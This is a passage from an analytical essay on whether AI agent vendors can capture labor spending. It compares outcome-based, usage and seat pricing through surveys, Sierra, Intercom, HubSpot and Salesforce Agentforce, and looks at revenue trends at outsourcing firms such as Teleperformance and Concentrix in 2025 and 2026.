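If prices fell to a tenth of today's and volume did not grow, Bek's ten markets would shrink to between $114 billion and $140 billion. Both Bek and Taylor expected the new model to produce a company with a market value of $1 trillion. If investors valued that company at ten times its yearly revenue, it would need $100 billion in yearly sales. That is 7% to 9% of what buyers now spend in the ten markets, but 71% to 88% of what they would spend at the lower prices.

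Buhler came closest to answering this objection in Sequoia's September 2026 essay *The Cognitive Revolution*. In 1865, the economist William Jevons observed that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Buhler expected that people would likewise use more thinking as it became cheaper, because many problems get little attention while thinking is expensive. For example, a radiologist spends minutes on a scan that might deserve hours, and a small business cannot afford a financial analyst.

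However, Jevons was describing how much coal Britain burned, and a vendor needs revenue. If the price falls to a quarter and volume triples, sellers earn 25% less. Demand will also respond differently from one service to another, as the contrast between tax returns and XBOW's security tests suggested. Companies might well start bargaining with thousands of small suppliers if the work cost almost nothing, so Buhler's reply fits procurement much better than accounting. Hunter G recorded that the 2026 keynote compared intelligence with aluminum, which was once so precious that Tiffany's displayed it and became so cheap after electrolysis that people threw it away. The comparison supports Buhler's case on volume, but it also shows how far a price can fall.

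### Rivals with the same models

Tavel had warned in 2023 that competition could force sellers of work to pass their savings on to customers. Bek cited Taylor's estimate that companies like Sierra earn gross margins of about 70%, compared with 90% for some software companies. On a service sold for $80, a 70% margin means that $24 goes to people and computing. A rival with the same costs could charge $40 and still earn a 40% margin. A better model lowers costs for both, so Bek's point that sellers of work benefit from each new model does not explain why any one of them could avoid cutting its price.

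Even early supporters of the thesis have accepted part of this. A year after its first estimate, Foundation Capital's *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity* acknowledged that differentiation had become harder because the leading models are available to everyone. After studying dozens of companies, the firm concluded that products now stand out through their implementation. Bek expected early sellers to collect data on what good judgement looks like in their field, and so to take on harder work over time. At AI Ascent 2026, Grady advised founders to build their defenses around the customer and to exploit the gap between what models can do and what large companies have put into use. These are good reasons to expect some vendors to outlast others, but weaker reasons to expect prices to stay near the cost of human labor, since a customer can use a slightly worse rival's offer to bargain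 for a discount.

The popularity of the thesis adds to the pressure, because more money for similar startups means more bidders for the same contracts. Beliūnas named Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and Bessemer as other investors looking for companies that sell AI's work, and joked that most readers wouldn't notice if the logos on their published theses were swapped. Madrona had also backed several such companies, including GrowthX, which combines marketing experts with AI in place of an agency.

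Customers might also do the work themselves with AI. When Kahn raised this, Bek replied that regulations require some services, such as financial audits, to come from outside the company, and that managers hire consultants partly to have someone else vouch for their decisions. Both are reasons to keep using outside providers, but the second favors well-known firms over startups.

### The people who remain

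Bek told Kahn that critics had misread the word "autopilot". He meant an aircraft's autopilot, where a pilot monitors the system and handles takeoff and landing. These companies would still employ people, and their margins would depend on how many. His best evidence came from insurance brokerage, where he said an AI-based startup sells ten times as much per human expert as a traditional broker. That figure covers one company in a field that Bek considers almost pure intelligence, and he said the efficiency was proven only in some categories. Document work for lawyers can need far more checking, as at EvenUp, which has more than 100 reviewers.

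Madrona was less worried about human labor. It pointed out that Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, got 30% to 40% of its revenue from professional services in the years before it went public. But Workday's consultants mostly helped customers get started, and customers need less of that help over time, whereas a broker or lawyer who handles the difficult cases at an AI company has more to do with every new client. Bek also conceded that selling services to large companies remains expensive and that he knew of no solution. Some buyers' forms require an hourly rate, which a vendor that charges by the outcome cannot provide.

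In *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (March 2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker wrote that contracts for off-the-shelf AI agents still resemble software contracts and rarely include warranties, indemnities or agreed service levels. An outsourcing company accepts responsibility for its staff's performance through these terms. The firm asked how customers could trust an autonomous agent whose developer will not accept responsibility for its performance. In 2024, Foundation Capital had defined service-as-software by the vendor's responsibility for the result. By that definition, many companies that advertise an AI worker are still selling software.

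## 2025 to December 2026: what vendors charged and where the money came from

A vendor that charges only for results accepts some of the responsibility that Faegre Drinker found missing from most agent contracts. In 2024 Huang and Grady expected AI companies to charge this way and the money to come from spending on services. Either prediction could be right without the other. EvenUp competes for labor spending but charges per document, while a company could pay for an agent per resolution with money from its software budget.

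### How many vendors charge by outcome

Growth Unhinged (2025), a newsletter on software pricing, surveyed more than 240 software companies in April and May 2025. Only 5% said their main pricing model was outcome-based, though 25% expected it to be by 2028. The 5% figure may be too high, since Kyle Poyar, who writes the newsletter, noted that some companies known for outcome-based pricing, including EvenUp, actually charge for work completed. AirHelp fits the term more strictly, as it takes 35% of the compensation it wins for passengers whose flights were delayed or canceled.

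Hybrid pricing was spreading faster, from 27% of the companies to 41% in a year. Growth Unhinged (2026) surveyed more than 230 companies and found that hybrid pricing was still the most common model, at 37%. The drop from 41% evidently reflects a different mix of companies, since only 25% of the 2026 respondents said they had used hybrid pricing a year before. Both surveys relied on the newsletter's readers. Its sponsor in 2026 was Metronome, which makes software for usage-based billing.

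The consulting firm AlixPartners reviewed the filings, announcements and published prices of 65 large software companies and their AI rivals, so its results did not depend on who answered a survey. *Outcome-based software pricing* reported that four of them, or 6%, had fully adopted outcome-based pricing. More than half of the other 61 still charged mainly by the seat. Of all 65, 72% had added AI credits or metered usage to their pricing. By AlixPartners' count, the customer bore the risk of poor performance at 53 companies, the vendor at four, and the two shared it at eight.

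All four outcome-based companies sell customer service agents. According to AlixPartners, the model works there because a support ticket is either closed or not, and the buyer already knows what it costs to have a person close one. A coding agent's output is harder to price because the code may run and still be of little value to the buyer. Outside customer service, the model appears where the result is a payment or a hire that someone would record anyway. Dex, for example, charges a success fee of 20% to 30%, as an executive search firm would, according to *The Digital Payroll* (2026) by Activant, a venture investor that had a stake in Metronome.

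Sierra, the main example used by Huang and Grady, still charges by outcome and has extended this pricing. Its founders wrote in *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), a funding announcement from November, that they charge for outcomes, "not usage or tokens". Their examples included a loan originated, a driver onboarded and an insurance claim paid. This claim is a little stronger than Sierra's pricing guide, which allows a charge per conversation when the agent only greets or routes customers.

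### What buyers say they want

Buyers like outcome-based pricing more than vendors' price lists suggest, but they like consumption-based pricing better. In the first half of 2026, the research firm Futurum surveyed people who make decisions about business software and found that 43% preferred to pay by consumption, 27% by outcome, and fewer than one in five per user (Kirkpatrick, 2026, *Are Outcome-Based and Hybrid AI Pricing Models Rewriting the Vendor Playbook?*).

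Futurum's second survey of the year asked about ordinary software and AI separately, with a surprising result, which Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Pricing Split*, summarized as buyers asking for the seat back:

| Preferred pricing | Core software | AI billed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Per seat | 12.6% | 42.3% |
| Consumption | 28.9% | 36.6% |
| Outcome | 22.2% | 21.1% |

Kirkpatrick's explanation is that buyers know what ordinary software costs them, but AI bills are new and volatile, so they want a ceiling. That is plausible, but the two columns are less comparable than they look. The core software column covers buyers who named pricing as a top concern, and the AI column covers buyers whose vendors bill separately for generative AI. Kirkpatrick wrote that both groups ranked the same five models, yet the three shares shown already add up to 100% for AI, compared with 64% for core software.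 If the core software column included only these three models, the share for seats would be about 20%, still far below the 42% for AI. Copilots may also explain some of the gap, because they are included in separately billed AI and a tool that each employee uses is naturally sold by the seat.

The investment bank Piper Sandler got a much lower figure for outcome-based pricing. Activant reported that when the bank asked software partners in early 2026 what enterprises prefer, 37% chose hybrid pricing and 7% chose outcome-based pricing.

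Buyers' spending plans did not clearly favor outcome-based vendors either. Kirkpatrick compared four surveys, from October 2025 to July 2026, of whether customers planned to spend more or less with each vendor. Zendesk's score, under per-resolution pricing, stayed within a few points of zero, meaning about as many customers planned cuts as increases. Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow, which use hybrid pricing, had steady positive scores. Kirkpatrick cautioned that the scores cover each vendor's whole product range and do not show that pricing caused the difference.

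### Defining, attributing and budgeting for an outcome

The consulting firm BCG cited a survey in which the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz asked buyers what made outcome-based pricing difficult. Of those buyers, 47% had trouble defining a clear, measurable outcome, 36% worried about predicting the cost, 25% had trouble agreeing with vendors on who deserved credit for the result, and 24% said that outcomes often depended on things the vendor did not control.

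Even a resolution, the simplest outcome vendors sell, can be hard to define. A customer who stops replying to an AI agent may be satisfied or may have given up. BCG described a customer service vendor whose clients disputed whether issues had been resolved. The vendor had to write more explicit definitions with them and set up an arbitration process. Definitions also have to change as products do. Activant noted that Intercom, the company behind the Fin agent, moved from charging for "resolutions" to charging for "outcomes" as Fin expanded into sales. Poyar warned that if each customer values a different outcome, the vendor ends up negotiating a separate contract with each one.

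Attribution becomes harder as the outcome gets closer to what the buyer ultimately wants. BCG gave the example of an agent that persuades customers to renew their subscriptions. It may do its job perfectly and still lose the renewal because the product is poor or the economy has weakened. HighRadius, which charges clients a fraction of what its AI saves them, has to agree with each client on what the work would have cost without it. Activant also pointed out that a vendor paid for winning disputes over card payments may wait weeks for a decision, by which time the billing period has closed.

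Outcome-based pricing makes budgeting hard even when the product works well. At Fin's price, the yearly bill for the support desk in the earlier example rises from $594,000 to $792,000 if the agent resolves 80% of issues instead of 60%. The company may save more than that on staff, but the manager who pays for the agent may not control the staff budget. Activant quoted SAP's finance chief as saying that buyers praise consumption pricing in theory but ask for something more predictable. Outcome-based pricing leaves buyers with the same uncertainty about volume.

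Parloa, another seller of customer service agents, objected instead that the vendor keeps the whole gain when an agent improves. If the agent settles a call in four minutes instead of eight, the vendor's costs fall but the customer pays the same fee. Parloa also argued that vendors charge a premium for the risk of not getting credit for results, and that the premium stays in the contract after performance has stabilized. Competition between vendors could remove both advantages, which would reduce the margins that investors hope for.

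In BCG's own survey of IT buyers, 91% were interested only in partially autonomous agents, which points to a more basic obstacle. When a person and an agent share a job, it is harder to tell which of them produced the result, and the employer is still paying the person.

### Four ways to pay for Agentforce

Salesforce's experience shows how a large incumbent responded to these difficulties. It launched Agentforce, its product for building and running AI agents, at $2 per conversation. Customers pushed back, according to Activant, and in May 2025 Salesforce added flexible credits that customers spend on individual actions. It later introduced an add-on with a price per user and a flat-rate license for large companies. As of spring 2026, Growth Unhinged reported, all four were on sale at once:

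| Agentforce pricing | What the customer pays for | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Per conversation | Each conversation, from $2 at launch | Usage-based |
| Flexible credits | Each action the agent takes | Usage-based |
| Add-on | Each person with access | Seat-based |
| Agentic Enterprise License Agreement | A flat fee | Subscription |

None of the four pricing options depends on an agreed result, and the third returns to charging per seat. BCG described an unnamed seller of customer relationship software with a similar history. Its customers resented paying as much for a short, simple exchange as for a long one, and its sales staff often had to offer large discounts to close deals. Credits tie the price more closely to the work done but are harder to understand. Activant reported that 30% of Salesforce's partners found the range of options confusing, and quoted a filing in which Salesforce told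 investors it had "limited experience with determining optimal pricing".

The flat-rate option gives customers the predictable bill they wanted. In March 2026 the staffing company Adecco signed a license for unlimited use of Agentforce through 2027. Adecco, which sells labor, aimed to have AI agents support more than half of its revenue by the end of the year. Salesforce is therefore helping to deliver services, but it charges Adecco the way software companies have long charged their biggest customers.

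### The price of a resolution

Prices for AI customer service are already low enough to test how much labor spending a vendor can capture. Intercom charges $0.99 for each issue its agent Fin resolves. Activant reports that the price was previously $2. In April 2026 HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, switched its own agent to outcome-based pricing at $0.50 per resolved conversation. Sierra does not publish a rate, but Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates it at about $1.50 in *Sierra vs Decagon*, roughly a tenth of what a human agent costs. That estimate is well below the $5 that Julien Bek used as an example.

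At these prices, the support desk would pay the following for 600,000 resolutions a year, which replace up to $3 million of labor:

| Vendor | Price per resolution | Yearly bill | Share of the labor replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra (Sacra's estimate) | $1.50 | $900,000 | 30% |
| Intercom's Fin | $0.99 | $594,000 | 20% |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | $300,000 | 10% |

At HubSpot's price, the vendor would still collect two and a half times the $120,000 that the desk would pay for software seats. But if vendors everywhere collected only a tenth of the labor spending they replaced, they would have to replace $3.5 trillion of it, about twice as much as at Fin's price, to match Huang and Grady's $350 billion for the move to cloud software. The products differ, and a bank may well pay Sierra more for an agent that can handle a disputed charge, but a buyer with simple questions to answer can now cite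 HubSpot's price of 50 cents.

Vendors do not seem to expect software-like margins at these prices. The median company in Growth Unhinged's 2026 survey aimed for a gross margin of about 50% on its AI products, and only 12% aimed for 80% or more. Bret Taylor estimated a margin of about 70% for companies like Sierra.

Prices could also rise. Activant reported a Gartner projection that the full cost of an AI resolution could exceed $3 by 2030, more than many human agents in lower-wage countries cost. Vendors charging $0.50 to $1.50 would then have to raise their prices or lose money, and their cheapest human competitors would become attractive again. However, Intercom's price cut and HubSpot's low price are evidence against a rise.

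### Which budget pays

Sierra's growth is strong evidence of demand. Sacra estimates that Sierra's annual recurring revenue was $26 million at the end of 2024, $130 million a year later and $400 million in October 2026. In November, Sierra reported more than $400 million and announced that it was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, about 75 times that revenue. Sequoia was again among the investors. Annual recurring revenue projects the current rate of sales over a year, so for a company paid by results, it depends on the agents continuing to produce results at the same rate.

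Companies may not have paid Sierra entirely out of their labor budgets. An agent may replace a support employee, but it may also replace a phone menu or an older chatbot, or answer questions that customers previously gave up on. Sacra writes that Sierra lets companies freeze or reduce their support headcount. A freeze avoids the expense of hiring more people but does not lower current labor spending.

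Growth Unhinged asked vendors in 2026 which budgets their customers use to pay for AI, and 70% said technology or software budgets. Among established software companies adding AI features, the figure was 75%. Companies built around AI were more likely to be paid from other budgets, with 35% citing services budgets and 15% citing headcount budgets.

The second group matters most for Huang and Grady's prediction because it includes the kind of company they had in mind. But only about 35 companies, 15% of the sample, were built around AI, so the 35% represents about a dozen companies and the 15% about five. These companies were also describing their customers' budgets, which they may not know in detail, and a startup has reason to tell investors that it is winning money from payroll. The answers still support a limited version of the prediction. Some AI companies are paid from services budgets,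 and more are paid from those than from the budgets that pay employees, as Bek had expected.

In a survey by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by Activant, 57% of IT leaders said they were paying for AI by moving money within existing budgets. Activant concluded that the money was coming from spending on other software, but IT departments also pay for contractors and outsourced support, so some of it could have come from services.

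### What happened to the outsourcing firms

If companies are replacing outsourced labor with AI, the firms that supply the labor should be losing revenue. Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centers around the world, had revenue of €2.53 billion in July to September 2026, down 1.2% from a year earlier after adjusting for currency movements and acquisitions, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026). The company had expected 2026 revenue to be flat or grow by up to 2%, but in November it forecast a fall of 1.5% to 2.5%.

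Teleperformance lost revenue mostly in content moderation for online platforms, a business that is shrinking as automation accelerates. Without it, revenue would have grown by 2%, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026). The difference implies that content moderation brought in roughly €75 million less than in the same quarter of 2025. This is the best evidence among the outsourcers' results that AI has reduced spending on labor, but it does not show that sellers of AI agents received the money, since a platform can automate moderation with its own models. Revenue grew in the rest of the company, which includes the customer service work that Sierra and Intercom want to take over.

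Concentrix, an American competitor, reported a similar fall in revenue, down 1.2% to $2.45 billion, in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. It also forecast less revenue for the next quarter than analysts had expected (StockStory, *Concentrix (NASDAQ:CNXC) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026). When Concentrix cut its profit forecast in July, however, its managers blamed uneven demand, restructuring costs and clients moving work offshore more quickly (StockStory, *Why Concentrix (CNXC) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today*, 2026). Work done in a cheaper country brings in less revenue even if just as many people do it.

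Activant saw a clearer shift from people to AI. It reported that the yearly value of traditional outsourcing contracts fell 14% in 2025 to $7.3 billion, the lowest since 2020. This figure probably covers only newly signed contracts, because Gartner had expected the whole market to reach $303 billion by 2027. New contracts would fall before total spending does. Activant's evidence from recruitment is weaker. Hays's fees for permanent hires fell 17% in the year to June 2025, but such fees fall whenever companies hire less, whether or not AI is the cause.

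If Sierra charges a tenth of what human agents cost, its revenue of $400 million a year corresponds to about $4 billion of human work. Teleperformance and Concentrix together take in roughly $20 billion a year, so a fall of 1.2% is about $240 million, far less than $4 billion. However, Sierra reached its current rate only in October. Many of its customers probably employed their own support staff, so the work need not have come from these two firms, and some of it may be work that nobody was paid to do before. Sierra's revenue alone is therefore weak evidence of how much companies have cut their labor spending.

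The outsourcers are also using AI. By the end of September 2026, Teleperformance had about 1,400 projects that included AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and over 35% of its clients used at least one of its AI products. ABC Bourse noted that it was still unclear how much revenue these brought in. Teleperformance already has the contracts and services budgets that startups hope to win, and it can keep them if it automates the work before its clients find someone else to do it.
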